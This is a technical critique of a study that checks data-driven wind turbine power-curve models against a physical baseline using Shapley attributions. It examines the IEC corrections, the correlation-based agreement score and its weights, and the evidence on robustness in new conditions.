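Letzgus and Müller plotted the baseline model's attributions against wind speed and found that those for density and turbulence both spiked around the cut-in speed. They interpreted the spikes as the model's failure to represent the start of production smoothly, a known difficulty in modelling power curves.

A hard threshold is enough to produce such a spike. For example, the simplified turbine produces 77 kW in a record with density 1.2 and wind speed 4.05 m/s. The reference values are a density of 1.1 and a wind speed of 3.5 m/s. At the reference density, a wind of 4.05 m/s acts like 3.93 m/s, which is below cut-in, so the output is zero. Changing density from its reference value to its actual value therefore adds nothing if wind speed is still at its reference value, and 77 kW if wind speed has already changed. The Shapley value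 of density is the average of these two contributions, about 38 kW.

At 4.2 m/s, the turbine runs at either density. Density adds only 7 kW when it is the second feature switched, and its Shapley value falls to less than 4 kW. The physical effect of air density does not change that much between 4.05 and 4.2 m/s. A data-driven model that predicts a gradual start-up would differ from the baseline model here and would probably be more accurate.

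The baseline model may also understate the effects of density and turbulence across the rest of the curve. Even the data-driven models whose attributions followed the baseline's most closely gave both features larger attributions than it did. According to Letzgus and Müller, more advanced physical simulations also suggest that the baseline understates these effects.

### How accurate the IEC corrections are

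The density correction has the simpler physics, but it treats density as constant during each ten-minute interval. Lee and colleagues cite two studies in which statistical models predicted power better with density as a separate input than with density-adjusted wind speed. The data-driven models in the wind study receive density separately, so they could learn a density effect that the correction misses.

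The turbulence correction is newer and less settled. The IEC added it to the standard in 2017 as Annex M. Tissot notes in *Turbulence Intensity normalisation of power curves and large-scale fleet validation* that the annex is informative, which means it offers guidance but isn't mandatory.

Lee and colleagues tested it with data from 55 turbine performance tests, which nine organisations contributed through an industry group. The organisations could not share their raw data, so each ran the same software and sent in only summaries of the errors. For each test, the software built a power curve from records in a narrow range of ordinary conditions, typically a turbulence intensity of 8 to 12% and a moderate change of wind speed with height. It then predicted output in all other conditions, first with the density correction alone and then with four methods that extended it, including the IEC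 turbulence correction. They measured the net error, which is total predicted power minus total actual power, divided by total actual power.

On average, adding the turbulence correction brought the net error in those other conditions closer to zero. The benefit was clearest in light, turbulent winds. In stronger winds with little turbulence, all the methods except the IEC method were significantly better than the density correction alone. The advantage of all four methods shrank as wind speed approached the rated speed, where turbulence has its largest effect on output.

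The results also varied widely between turbines. All four methods reduced the net error in 14 of the 52 tests that passed quality control, and all four increased it in seven. None of the methods significantly reduced the spread of errors in those other conditions as a whole. When Lee and colleagues repeated the analysis without the tests that had improved most and with a stricter threshold for significance, the average improvement in those conditions was no longer significant. An operator can therefore expect the correction to help a little across many turbines, but not necessarily on a particular one.

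Vratsinis and colleagues cite this work as evidence that the correction can both overcompensate and undercompensate. Lee and colleagues call the corrections imprecise, and the mixed results fit either description. The North Sea data give a more direct test because they show what remains of the turbulence effect after the correction. Vratsinis and colleagues correlated the difference between measured output and the manufacturer's curve with turbulence intensity at each wind speed. A perfect correction would bring that correlation to zero.

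They had more than 600,000 ten-minute records after filtering, and divided the turbines they studied into front, middle and rear sections relative to the prevailing wind. The effect of the correction depended on the section and the wind speed:

| Wind speed relative to rated | Front and middle sections | Rear section |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | Correlation falls by about half | Correction overshoots, and the correlation becomes negative |
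| Above 0.84 | Most of the dependence disappears | Most of the dependence disappears |

A correlation can also fall because a correction adds noise, so Vratsinis and colleagues checked the scatter of power at each wind speed as well. Of the corrections they tried, only the turbulence correction clearly reduced the scatter, and only below rated speed. This suggests that it removes a real effect there.

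The overshoot in the rear section probably comes from *wakes*, the slow and disturbed air behind other turbines. Wakes add turbulence, but a turbine may respond differently to wake turbulence than to turbulence of the same intensity in open wind. The IEC developed its corrections mainly for isolated turbines. Turbines A to D are much smaller and on land, so the North Sea figures do not apply directly to them. But they share a site, and if one often stands in another's wake, its baseline model could overstate turbulence's contribution in light winds.

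Even in open wind, averaging accounts for only part of turbulence's effect. Bardal (2017), in *Influence of turbulence on wind turbine power curves*, also lists a direct effect on the rotor's aerodynamics. The IEC method corrects only for averaging, which covers "allegedly 50%" of the total effect, according to Andrade in *EDiGaPS*. Andrade also found that the method tends to overcompensate and so overestimate annual energy production. Andrade works for the energy software company Delfos Energy and was presenting a rival method, which corrected an average of 60.2% of the turbulence effect in its tests.

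Based on these studies, the baseline model is a better guide to the effect of density than to the effect of turbulence. A data-driven model that has learned a turbine's true response to turbulence should not match the baseline exactly, so a low score on turbulence alone is weak evidence of a fault.

### The mistake in the published baseline model

Letzgus and Müller's implementation of the baseline model also contained a small mistake in the turbulence correction, which they acknowledge in the sltzgs repository on GitHub. They noticed it when they released their code, after the journal had published the paper. According to their notice, recalculating the results will change the numbers slightly. The repository includes both the old and the corrected versions of the model.

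The mistake does not affect the test errors of the five data-driven models in the main comparison, because they were trained without the baseline model. It could affect a follow-up experiment on turbine A, in which Letzgus and Müller used the baseline model to filter the training data of some networks and trained others to predict only the baseline model's error. The mistake does affect the baseline model's errors and attributions, and therefore every published agreement score. The attributions for turbulence are the most vulnerable to the mistake. Those for wind speed and density could also change, because Shapley values divide the combined effects of features among them, and a change in the turbulence correction changes those effects.

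The notice says the reported observations remain valid but gives no revised figures. The claim is easy to believe for wind speed, which dominates the output and which every data-driven model used in nearly the same way as the baseline model. It is harder to judge for turbulence, where average agreement was low and the mistake could explain some of the disagreement. Readers can check the claim with the repository, which includes the trained models, their stored attributions and a notebook for comparing them. They have to download the turbine data separately from EDP, the energy company that owns it.

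## The agreement score and what correlation ignores

In the third step of the check, the modeller correlates the two models' attribution profiles for each feature and combines the correlations into the agreement score.

The most common measure is the Pearson correlation. If a_k and b_k are the two models' attributions on record k, and ā and b̄ are the averages over all records, then

r = Σ(a_k − ā)(b_k − b̄) / √[ Σ(a_k − ā)² × Σ(b_k − b̄)² ]

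The numerator is positive when both attributions tend to be above average on the same records. The denominator divides out the spread of each profile and keeps r between −1 and 1. r stays the same if every attribution in one profile doubles or increases by 50 kW.

In *Towards transparent and robust data-driven wind turbine power curve models*, an earlier version of the wind study, Letzgus and Müller (2023) acknowledge that measuring similarity to a physical model penalises a data-driven model even when it corrects a known weakness in the physics. They therefore use the correlation to find models that correlate poorly, which they take as a sign of a clear conflict with known physics, rather than trying to maximise it. Correlation also ignores differences in the size of the attributions, which suits a baseline model that probably understates the effects of density and turbulence.

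According to the sltzgs repository, the attributions come from the validation records, about 5,000 for each turbine. A modeller can therefore calculate the score without waiting for a test year.

### The weights

The published weights are 0.8 for wind speed, 0.15 for density and 0.05 for turbulence intensity:

agreement score = 0.8 r_wind + 0.15 r_density + 0.05 r_turbulence

Letzgus and Müller chose them to reflect how much each feature matters for power output, and concede that the choice may look "somewhat arbitrary". Their detailed table of results weights the three features equally, as did the earlier version of the study. The difference is large, as the figures for the large neural network show:

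| Turbine | Wind speed | Density | Turbulence | Published weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| B | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.92 |

For turbine A, the weighted sum is 0.8 + 0.0765 + 0.017 = 0.8935. Wind speed contributes 0.8 of that, as it does for every model in the main comparison, because all of them have a wind-speed correlation of 1.00 to two decimal places. None of these models can score below 0.8 unless one of its other correlations is negative.

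A poor model can therefore score 0.85. In the earlier version, Letzgus and Müller plotted the attributions of the networks with the highest and lowest equal-weight scores, both of them small. The network for turbine B scored 0.93 and had captured the physics in an almost textbook way, while the network for turbine A scored 0.51 and failed in most respects. With a wind-speed correlation of 1.00, an equal-weight score of 0.51 means that the other two correlations add up to 0.53. If neither is negative, the published weights would give that network a score between 0.83 and 0.88.

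### Whether the findings depend on the weights

Letzgus and Müller state that their findings do not depend on the weights, because completeness links the features. Completeness does mean that if two models make the same prediction relative to the same reference output, and one attributes 15 kW more to turbulence, it must attribute 15 kW less in total to the other features. But the correlations can still vary almost independently, as in the constructed example below. The table gives attributions in kilowatts and omits those for density, which are identical in both models.

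| Record | Wind speed, baseline | Wind speed, model | Turbulence, baseline | Turbulence, model | Sum for either model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 85 | 5 | 20 | 105 |
| 2 | 500 | 495 | 10 | 15 | 510 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1,005 | 15 | 10 | 1,015 |
| 4 | 1,500 | 1,515 | 20 | 5 | 1,520 |

The two models make the same predictions, but their turbulence profiles have a correlation of −1. The wind speed attributions offset the difference, and they are so large that their correlation is still 1.00. The model's agreement score is 0.90 with the published weights and 0.33 with equal weights.

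The published results also show that two models can have the same correlation for one feature but different correlations for another. On turbine D, piecewise linear regression and the small network both have a density correlation of 0.84, but their turbulence correlations are 0.83 and 0.48, respectively.

Even so, the model rankings change little between the two sets of weights. The table below shows both scores, calculated from the published correlations, with the equal-weight score first.

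| Model | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piecewise linear | 0.84 / 0.96 | 0.91 / 0.98 | 0.91 / 0.98 | 0.89 / 0.97 |
| Small neural network | 0.75 / 0.94 | 0.90 / 0.98 | 0.88 / 0.97 | 0.77 / 0.95 |
| Random forest | 0.68 / 0.90 | 0.86 / 0.97 | 0.77 / 0.94 | 0.87 / 0.96 |
| Large neural network | 0.62 / 0.89 | 0.92 / 0.98 | 0.87 / 0.96 | 0.82 / 0.96 |
| Piecewise polynomial | 0.62 / 0.88 | 0.90 / 0.97 | 0.82 / 0.94 | 0.80 / 0.95 |

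(For the large network on turbine D, the paper prints an average of 0.86, but the three correlations beside it average 0.82.)

Switching between the two sets of weights never reverses the order of two models on the same turbine, though it creates or breaks a few ties. So the claim holds for these two sets, but not because of completeness, and other weights would change the order. On turbine A, the large network is 0.13 better than polynomial regression on density and 0.13 worse on turbulence, so which model looks better depends on which of these features has the larger weight. If only density counted, the small network on turbine D would move from last place to joint second.

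The weights also affect which models a cut-off rejects. On turbine A, the gap between the best and worst models is 0.23 with equal weights and 0.08 with the published ones. A rule such as "reject anything below 0.7" would remove three of the five models with equal weights and none with the published ones.

An average can also hide large changes in its parts. The earlier version of the study used a baseline model fitted to each turbine's own data. The random forests appear to be the same in both versions, since their test errors are identical. On turbine A, their density correlation fell from 0.70 with the old baseline model to 0.52 with the new one, while their turbulence correlation rose from 0.30 to 0.51. Their equal-weight score only changed from 0.67 to 0.68. The separate correlations are therefore more informative than either average. Scores are comparable only if they come from the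 same baseline model.

### Three faults that correlation can miss

A separate correlation for density can still mislead. The four records in the next table combine light or strong wind with air that is slightly or much denser than the reference value. The table compares the baseline model's density attributions with those of three faulty models, in round numbers of kilowatts.

| Wind | Air | Baseline | Ten times too large | Reversed | Same boost at any density |
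|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Slightly denser | 5 | 50 | −5 | 10 |
| Light | Much denser | 15 | 150 | −15 | 10 |
| Strong | Slightly denser | 50 | 500 | −50 | 100 |
| Strong | Much denser | 150 | 1,500 | −150 | 100 |
| **Correlation with baseline** | | | 1 | −1 | 0.78 |

Correlation doesn't measure the size of an effect, so a model that makes the density effect ten times too large still gets a perfect correlation. On the rising part of the power curve, air that is 5% denser should raise output by 5%, but this model would raise it by 50%.

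Prediction error would expose a fault this large, which is one reason to read the score beside the error, but it is less useful for detecting smaller faults. In a 10 m/s wind, the simplified turbine produces 1,157 kW, and an extra 0.02 kg/m³ of density adds about 19 kW. Suppose a model doubles that effect and also makes unrelated errors of 35 kW. On a set of such records, its RMSE would be 40 kW, and a modeller would probably notice. If the effect were only 25% too large, the RMSE would be 35.3 kW. That increase of 0.3 kW is smaller than the variation between training runs of the small network on turbine A. The model's response to another feature that usually varies with density can also offset the excess in the prediction.

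Adding a constant to a whole profile also leaves the correlation unchanged. Subtracting 200 kW from each of the baseline's attributions gives −195, −185, −150 and −50. Every sign is now wrong, but the correlation is still 1. A smooth model is unlikely to behave like this, because a feature at its reference value always has an attribution of zero, so the model's output would have to drop abruptly just above that value.

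A model that has wrongly learned that denser air lowers output can have a density correlation of −1. If its other two correlations are both 1, its score with the published weights is 0.8 − 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.70. Squaring the correlations would turn the −1 into 1 and raise the score to a perfect 1.00.

It is unclear whether the published figures are squared. The symbol R²_phys suggests that they are, but Letzgus introduced the quantity in the two-turbine study as "correlation coefficients", Letzgus and Müller use the same words, and the documentation in the sltzgs repository calls the stored values correlations. This wording suggests ordinary signed correlations. The published averages are all positive, so they fit either reading. If the values are squares, the large network's density figure of 0.51 on turbine A would correspond to a correlation of 0.71 or −0.71. The repository includes the models'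 attributions and stored correlations, so recalculating a single value would show which reading is correct.

**A shared dependence on wind speed.** The last model in the table adds power whenever density is above its reference value, but the amount does not depend on how dense the air is. It has learned almost nothing about density, yet its correlation is 0.78. Both profiles have an average of 55, so the calculation is short:

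| Baseline minus 55 | Model minus 55 | Product |
|---|---|---|
| −50 | −45 | 2,250 |
| −40 | −45 | 1,800 |
| −5 | 45 | −225 |
| 95 | 45 | 4,275 |

The products sum to 8,100. The squared deviations sum to 13,150 for the baseline and 8,100 for the model, so r = 8,100 / √(13,150 × 8,100) = 0.78. The correlation is high because density has a larger attribution in strong wind than in light wind in both models.

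A general formula shows when this happens. Below rated speed, the baseline's density attribution is roughly D × W, where D is how far density is above its reference value and W is a factor that grows with the cube of wind speed. The faulty model's attribution is proportional to W alone. Let c_D and c_W be the standard deviations of D and W, each divided by its mean. If density and wind speed vary independently,

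r = c_W / √(c_W² + c_D² + c_W² c_D²)

In the example, c_D is 0.5 and c_W is 0.82, which again gives a correlation of 0.78. The correlation rises as wind speed varies more, up to a limit of 1/√(1 + c_D²), or 0.89 here.

The choice of reference point contributes to this. With the training minimum as the reference, D is never negative and its mean is large compared with its spread. With the average density as the reference, D would average zero, and the baseline's profile would have a correlation of about zero with any profile that depended on wind speed alone. Using the training minimum makes attributions easier to read, but it also makes it easier for a model to get a high density correlation.

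Across the five data-driven models and four turbines, the published density correlations also average 0.78. This match doesn't show that the models learned only a flat boost, because real records have a different mix of winds and densities from the example. To find how much of the correlation comes from wind speed, a modeller can replace each of the baseline's density attributions with the baseline's average at that wind speed, then correlate the result with the original profile. In the example, the averages are 10, 10, 100 and 100, the same as the faulty model's attributions. A data-driven model's correlation must be higher than the resulting figure to provide any evidence that the model has learned the effect of density itself.

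### Other measures of agreement

Several other measures could replace the plain correlation or accompany it. They give these results for the three faulty models:

| Measure | Ten times too large | Reversed | Same boost at any density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 1 | −1 | 0.78 |
| Squared correlation | 1 | 1 | 0.62 |
| Rank correlation | 1 | −1 | 0.89 |
| Attributions with the same sign | 100% | 0% | 100% |
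| Normalised RMSE (0 is best) | 9 | 2 | 0.45 |
| Correlation at a fixed wind speed | 1 | −1 | Undefined |

Keeping the sign of the correlation takes no extra work and exposes a reversed effect. The share of attributions that have the same sign in both models also exposes it, and is easier to explain to an engineer. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026), a study of a system with known equations, reports sign agreement separately from rank and magnitude correlation.

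*Rank correlation*, also called Spearman correlation, replaces each attribution with its rank in the profile, from lowest to highest, so a few very large attributions cannot dominate the result. It still does not detect effects of the wrong size, and it scores the flat boost even higher than ordinary correlation does.

This matters most for turbulence. In the simplified turbine, a turbulence intensity of 0.15 changes output by +40, +43, −54, −297, −81 and −21 kW at 8, 10, 11, 12, 14 and 16 m/s. Suppose a model gets the sign wrong at the two lowest speeds, giving −40 and −43 kW, but is otherwise exact. With one record at each speed, its ordinary correlation with the correct values is still 0.95, because the large loss at 12 m/s outweighs the values at the other speeds. The rank correlation is 0.77. A list of signs by wind speed shows the fault more clearly than either correlation.

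A measure of magnitude error can detect an effect of the wrong size. Stiller and colleagues report one alongside the correlation in their work on neural operators. Their *normalised RMSE* is exactly 1 when all attributions are zero, which is consistent with dividing the root mean squared difference between two profiles by the root mean square of the reference profile. The table above uses this definition.

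Their results show why normalised RMSE is useful alongside correlation. They compared quick estimates of a network's Shapley values with an estimate for the same network that took much more computation. In a shallow-water simulation with 1,024 input points, their own method had a median correlation of 0.923 and a normalised RMSE of 0.527. A competing method had a slightly lower correlation, 0.910, but a clearly smaller error, 0.416, so the better method depends on which measure is used. In other tests, a gradient-based method gave zero attribution everywhere, which left its correlation undefined, but its normalised RMSE was still 1. The agreement score would also be undefined for a wind model that ignored turbulence completely.

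Stiller and colleagues were estimating one correct set of values, so any difference in size was an error. In the wind study, the sizes of the baseline's attributions are doubtful, so a modeller could instead fit a straight line through the pairs of attributions and report its slope. The slope is how many kilowatts the data-driven model's attribution rises for each kilowatt rise in the baseline's. A slope of 1.3 for density might reflect an effect that the baseline understates, while a slope of 10 would need an explanation.

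Calculating one correlation over all features together also takes size into account. In *ExplainerPFN*, Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026) estimate Shapley values from a model's inputs and predictions, without access to the model. They use Pearson correlation as their main measure because it captures relative magnitude as well as sign. It captures relative magnitude only when calculated across features, not within a single feature's profile.

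In one test, Fonseca and Stoyanovich applied their method to a model that used age, education, income and sex to predict whether people in Alabama had public health insurance. The estimates for education and income had a nearly linear relationship with the true Shapley values, but those for age were too large. The overall correlation was 0.32. They conclude that the method recovers the order and direction of effects but misjudges their size across features.

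For wind turbines, a combined correlation would detect only gross errors. Suppose wind speed has attributions of 100, 100, 1,000 and 1,000 kW on the four records in the density example, in both models. The correlation over all eight attributions falls from 1 to 0.99 if the density effect is twice as large as it should be, and to 0.56 if it is ten times as large.

None of these measures accounts for the shared dependence on wind speed. To control for it, the modeller can divide the records into narrow wind-speed bands, correlate the density profiles within each band, and average the results. Bands of 0.5 m/s are a natural choice because the IEC standard for measuring power curves uses them. Letzgus already plots the average and range of attributions at each wind speed, so readers can make the same comparison by eye and also see differences in size.

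Within a narrow band of wind speeds, the cube of wind speed varies little, so most of the variation in the baseline's density attributions comes from density itself. In a band from 9.75 to 10.25 m/s, with the same spread of densities as before, the formula gives the flat-boost model a correlation of 0.09, down from 0.78. If wind speed were exactly constant, the model's profile would be flat and the correlation undefined, as in the table.

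Dividing the records into wind-speed bands leaves fewer for each correlation. With 5,000 validation records and 20 bands, each band would contain 250 on average, and bands for strong winds would have far fewer. The modeller can add the training records, because calculating attributions does not require measured output. Well above rated speed, air density should have almost no effect in either model, so its correlations there would mostly reflect noise, and comparing the sizes of the attributions directly is better. Wind speed itself still needs a correlation over the whole range, because its attributions hardly vary within a band.

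For density and turbulence, a slope and a signed correlation within bands would together detect all three faults. Researchers can calculate both for the wind study from the trained models in *models_XAI4WindPowerCurves* (2025), without retraining.

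## Whether agreement with physics predicts performance in new conditions

Letzgus and Müller want models to agree with the physics because they expect such models to keep predicting well when conditions change. The argument has four premises:

1. The physics in the baseline model also holds in conditions that the training data do not cover.
2. A data-driven model that follows this physics on the available data will follow it in other conditions too.
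3. Feature attributions show whether a model follows the physics.
4. The agreement score measures how closely it does so.

The fourth premise is only partly true, because correlation doesn't measure the size of an effect and can be high just because both profiles depend on wind speed. The other three premises also have exceptions.

### Where the argument can fail

The formula for the power in wind holds in any season, but the baseline model adds approximations, such as the turbulence correction, that work better in some conditions than in others. None of the baseline's three inputs represents ice on the blades or wear in the machine, so its physics is a better guide to new weather than to changes in the turbine.

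A model can follow the physics perfectly on the available data and then depart from it. Suppose a random forest learns the simplified turbine's output from a calm month in which the wind never exceeded 8 m/s. A forest averages outputs from its training records, so it cannot predict more than the highest output among them. With density at 1.2 kg/m³ and steady wind, the two models give these outputs:

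| Wind speed (m/s) | Baseline model (kW) | Forest (kW) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 74 | 74 |
| 6 | 250 | 250 |
| 8 | 593 | 593 |
| 10 | 1,157 | 593 |
| 12 | 2,000 | 593 |

The two models' wind-speed attributions have a correlation of 1 on the first three records and 0.76 on all five. A cubic formula fitted to the same calm month would get all five records right, but at 14 m/s it would predict 3,176 kW from a turbine that produces at most 2,000 kW. Agreement in light wind cannot distinguish between the forest, the cubic formula and a model that has the whole curve right.

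River models show a similar problem. *HydroTuring* (2026) is a set of 37 tests of whether models that predict river flow obey physical principles. Eleven of them applied to an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a neural network that carries information forward through a sequence of weather records. The LSTM passed tests that it could satisfy through its structure or a plausible response to climate, but failed every test with inputs outside the range of its training data. It never predicted low flow during two years without rain, because it had learned a minimum flow from the rivers it was trained on. Adding 120 millimetres of rain made its predicted runoff fall by 0.18 millimetres a day. Yet the overall share of rain that became runoff in its predictions was 0.34, inside the permitted range of 0.12 to 1.05. The tests check outputs rather than attributions, so they do not show how closely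 the network's attributions would have agreed with physics in familiar weather.

A related limit is that attributions cannot establish that a model satisfies a physical rule for every possible input, because they explain predictions only for particular inputs. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026) examines 33 models that predict whether the ground will slide sideways in an earthquake. One rule is that stronger shaking should never lower the predicted hazard. Unconstrained models were 74 to 84% accurate but almost never satisfied this rule over the full range of shaking. Models constrained to satisfy it always did, but were only 68 to 71% accurate. Attributions can still reveal violations among the records they cover. In a plot of Shapley values for one unconstrained model, the attribution for shaking dropped sharply between 0.42 and 0.52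 times the acceleration of gravity.

Models that agree with the physics could still do better in new conditions most of the time, but experiments are needed to find out whether they do.

### Training on less than a year

Letzgus and Müller tested whether agreement with physics predicts performance in new conditions by training models on periods ranging from two weeks to twelve months and testing each model on the full separate test year. A model trained on two weeks of July weather therefore had to predict output in January.

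For each period length, they spread twelve periods evenly over the training year and trained one model of each type on each period. They used a random fifth of each period's records as validation data. The analysis includes only models that beat the baseline model on this data, about 91% of the total.

For models trained on three months of data or less, the correlations with test error were as follows:

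| Measure | Correlation with test error |
|---|---|
| Validation error | 0.26 |
| Agreement score | −0.63 |
| Agreement on each feature separately | −0.84, −0.61 and −0.26 |

The negative sign means that models with higher agreement tended to have lower test errors. A straight-line relationship with the agreement score accounts for 40% of the variation in test error, compared with 7% for validation error (these figures are the squared correlations). The agreement score was clearly the better guide in this experiment, though it left most of the variation unexplained.

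The preprint uses the same symbol for all three single-feature values, so it is unclear which value belongs to which feature. If they follow the paper's usual order, −0.84 is for wind speed, −0.61 for density and −0.26 for turbulence. That is plausible because a model that has learned only part of the power curve will make large errors when wind speed increases.

It would also limit what we can conclude from the experiment about models trained on a full year of data. Those models all have a wind-speed correlation of 1.00, so the correlation that best predicted test error can't distinguish between them. Only the correlations for density and turbulence can, and they were more weakly linked to test error. The wind-speed correlation alone would also have predicted test error better than the score that combines all three.

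In an earlier version of the study, data-driven models consistently beat the baseline only with at least six months of training data, but some trained on just two weeks beat it over the full test year. Letzgus and Müller found that low validation error did not reliably identify these robust models and that the strategy a model had learned was a much better indicator.

However, that version's baseline model came from the full training year, so a high score partly meant agreement with data that the short-trained model had never received. The later baseline does not have this problem.

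In the earlier two-turbine study, Letzgus ran a different test, on turbine B only. He trained the models on records close to the manufacturer's power curve and tested them on records from the test year that were far from it. (The paper gives the cut-off as 100 MW, which must mean 100 kW for a 2 MW turbine.) Models with more physical strategies were more accurate on these unusual records. But the filter selects records by their output, not by their weather, so they may include faulty readings and odd turbine behaviour as well as rare conditions. The result is consistent with the later experiment but is weaker evidence about new weather.

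### Why validation error did so badly

In the shortened-training experiment, the validation records came from the same few weeks as the training records, so validation error was unlikely to predict how a model would perform in another season. An operator with three months of data could instead train on the first two and validate on the third. That would still miss most of the year, but it would be a harder test than validating on a random fifth of the records. The experiment does not show whether the agreement score would predict performance better than this harder test.

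Combining models from different periods puts validation error at a further disadvantage. Errors in kilowatts tend to be small in a calm month, because the turbine produces little power, but a calm month is also poor preparation for the rest of the year. In this invented example, two models train on a calm month and two on a windy one:

| Training month | Model | Validation error (kW) | Test error (kW) |
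|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | First | 15 | 70 |
| Calm | Second | 18 | 80 |
| Windy | First | 38 | 45 |
| Windy | Second | 41 | 55 |

Within each month, the model with the lower validation error also has the lower test error. Across all four models, the correlation between the two errors is −0.87, so lower validation error appears to predict worse performance. But an operator with one month of data has to choose among models trained on that month, and a correlation across many months does not measure how well validation error or the agreement score guides that choice. It would be more direct to select one model per period by validation error and another by agreement score, then compare their test errors.

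The length of the training period may account for part of the score's success. In the earlier version, longer periods gave strategies that were more physical on average, as well as better predictions. Some of the −0.63 could therefore reflect the difference between two weeks of data and three months, which the operator knows without calculating any attributions. Excluding models that failed to beat the baseline could also have weakened the correlation, because it removes many of the highest validation errors, and narrowing the range of a measure tends to weaken its correlations.

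The number of models also makes the result look more precise than it is. Twelve three-month training periods drawn from one year must overlap, so models trained on periods of the same length share much of their data. The four turbines stand on one site and have much the same weather, and every model is tested on the same year. If the experiment amounted to 12 independent cases, the 95% confidence interval would run from −0.88 to −0.09 for the agreement score and from −0.37 to 0.73 for validation error. The true number is unknown and may be higher than 12, but it is far below the number of models.

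The new conditions were mostly other seasons at the same site. The experiment provides no evidence about how well a model would perform at another wind farm or after the turbine has aged for ten years.

### Which records the attributions covered

The comparison with validation error also depends on which weather record the modeller uses to calculate the attributions. The calculation does not require measured output, so the record can come from outside the training period. In the random forest example, the score would be perfect if calculated from the calm month, but a score calculated from a full year of weather would show that the forest fails in strong wind.

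The available descriptions do not make clear which records Letzgus and Müller used for the shortened training periods. The sltzgs repository describes using validation records, but this appears to apply only to the models trained on the full year. In the two-turbine study, Letzgus calculated the explanations on the test set.

If the attributions covered only the short training period, the result is impressive, because the score was based on the same weather as validation error and still identified robust models. If they covered a whole year, the score reflected conditions that validation error could not include. The check would still be legitimate, since an operator might have a year of weather records from a measuring mast before a turbine has run for a year. But the experiment would then be weaker evidence for the value of attributions, because any test that used the additional weather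 might have done better than validation error.

Rerunning the experiment both ways would answer the question. The repository lists the records' time stamps and includes a function that calculates attributions for any data. It stores only one or ten models of each type per turbine and has no separate sets for shorter periods, so a researcher would have to train the shorter-period models again. The rerun should also use one reference point per turbine, because the lowest air density in a cold fortnight is higher than the lowest in the year.

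### Comparing predictions instead of attributions

With a year of weather records, a modeller could skip the attributions and compare the two models' predictions. In the random forest example, the predictions have the same correlation as the wind-speed attributions, 0.76, because only wind speed differs from its reference value. The root mean squared difference between the predictions is 678 kW, which shows the problem even more clearly. Comparing predictions takes the size of the error into account and needs one output per record from each model, instead of the eight that Shapley values require.

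Attributions can reveal faults in two features that cancel out and leave the predictions unchanged. Comparing predictions misses these faults as long as the two features keep varying together. Letzgus and Müller do not test how often such faults cause problems in a new season. They compare the agreement score with validation error, but not with the difference between the two models' predictions. Their experiment therefore supports comparison with a physical model, but leaves open whether the comparison has to use attributions.

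*Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025) compares surrogate models, which are fast approximations of slow computer simulations. For every pair of surrogates, it measures how similar their predictions are and how similar their feature attributions (Shapley values) are. The correlation between the two kinds of similarity ranged from 0.27 to 0.92, depending on the measures used. Comparing attributions would add little to comparing predictions at 0.92, but could add a lot at 0.27.

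The same study recommends keeping surrogates whose attributions agree with one another, on the grounds that they are the most physically sound. This is riskier than comparing each surrogate with an independent physical model, because surrogates trained on the same data can learn the same fault.

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) found that how often pairs of neural network classifiers give the same answer can predict their accuracy in new conditions, even when the correct answers are unknown. The method worked for many different networks and datasets, though the paper does not present it as universal. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) warned that the method would systematically overestimate accuracy when the training data contained spurious correlations. Networks that rely on the same misleading feature can agree with each other and all be wrong. This is a reason to compare a wind model's predictions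 with the baseline's rather than with those of other trained models.

### Evidence from image classifiers

Researchers have tested the link between good attributions and robustness more often on images, with conflicting results. In these tests, they usually compare the attributions with a region that an expert considers relevant.

In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) set out to confirm the link but found evidence against it. They trained networks to detect disease in chest X-rays, using data with a misleading clue. In one task, 90% of the patients with enlarged hearts came from one of two X-ray collections, and in the other, 90% of the pneumonia cases came from one of two camera views. The test data reversed these proportions, so a network that relied on the clue would do badly.

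They then tried several ways of making networks ignore the irrelevant parts of an image. The table gives each network's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. "Overlap" is the area shared by the relevant region and the pixels with the highest attributions, divided by the total area the two cover.

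| Training method | Heart: AUC | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Scramble the pixels outside the region | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Penalise changes in the network's internal values when those pixels are scrambled | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Penalise attributions outside the region | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |

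For both enlarged hearts and pneumonia, whichever method had the highest AUC had slightly worse overlap than ordinary training. For pneumonia, the method with the best overlap performed no better than chance. Across all training runs, Viviano and colleagues found no positive correlation between AUC and overlap on the X-rays.

Viviano and colleagues did find a strong link on artificial images, where the task was to count crosses and the misleading clue was a simple box in a corner, well away from the crosses. In an X-ray, however, a network can pick up misleading features inside the relevant region, which overlap cannot detect. Viviano and colleagues add that their samples were small and the shifts large, so they do not rule out a link in other settings.

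The wind check is stricter than overlap, because a model that uses the right feature in the wrong way can get a low score. It is therefore more likely to predict robustness, but it may not. On a simulated chaotic system, *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* reports the least agreement with the physics in the regions where the network forecast best.

Other image studies support the link. *From Attribution to Action* (2025) trained classifiers to base their answers on relevant regions, then tested them on photograph collections not used in their training. A classifier trained on LabelMe was 96.63% accurate on Caltech101, compared with 91.92% for the best competing method. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) also reports strong results for most pairs of training and test collections. It suggests that noisy attributions may explain the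 weaker results, since they can sometimes reinforce a spurious correlation.

Both studies changed how the classifiers were trained, so they do not show that attributions can identify which ordinarily trained models are robust. The changes in training may also have helped for some reason other than better attributions. On the X-rays, scrambling irrelevant pixels improved performance without improving the attributions.

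### A weaker claim and no known replication

In their first abstract, Letzgus and Müller described physically reasonable strategies as "better indicators" of robustness than validation or test errors. They softened this claim in the revised abstract, which describes learned strategies as useful "in addition to test set errors", especially when data are scarce.

The revised wording fits the evidence better. The shortened-training experiment tested how well the score predicted error over the full test year, so it could only compare the score with validation error, not show that the score was better than test error.

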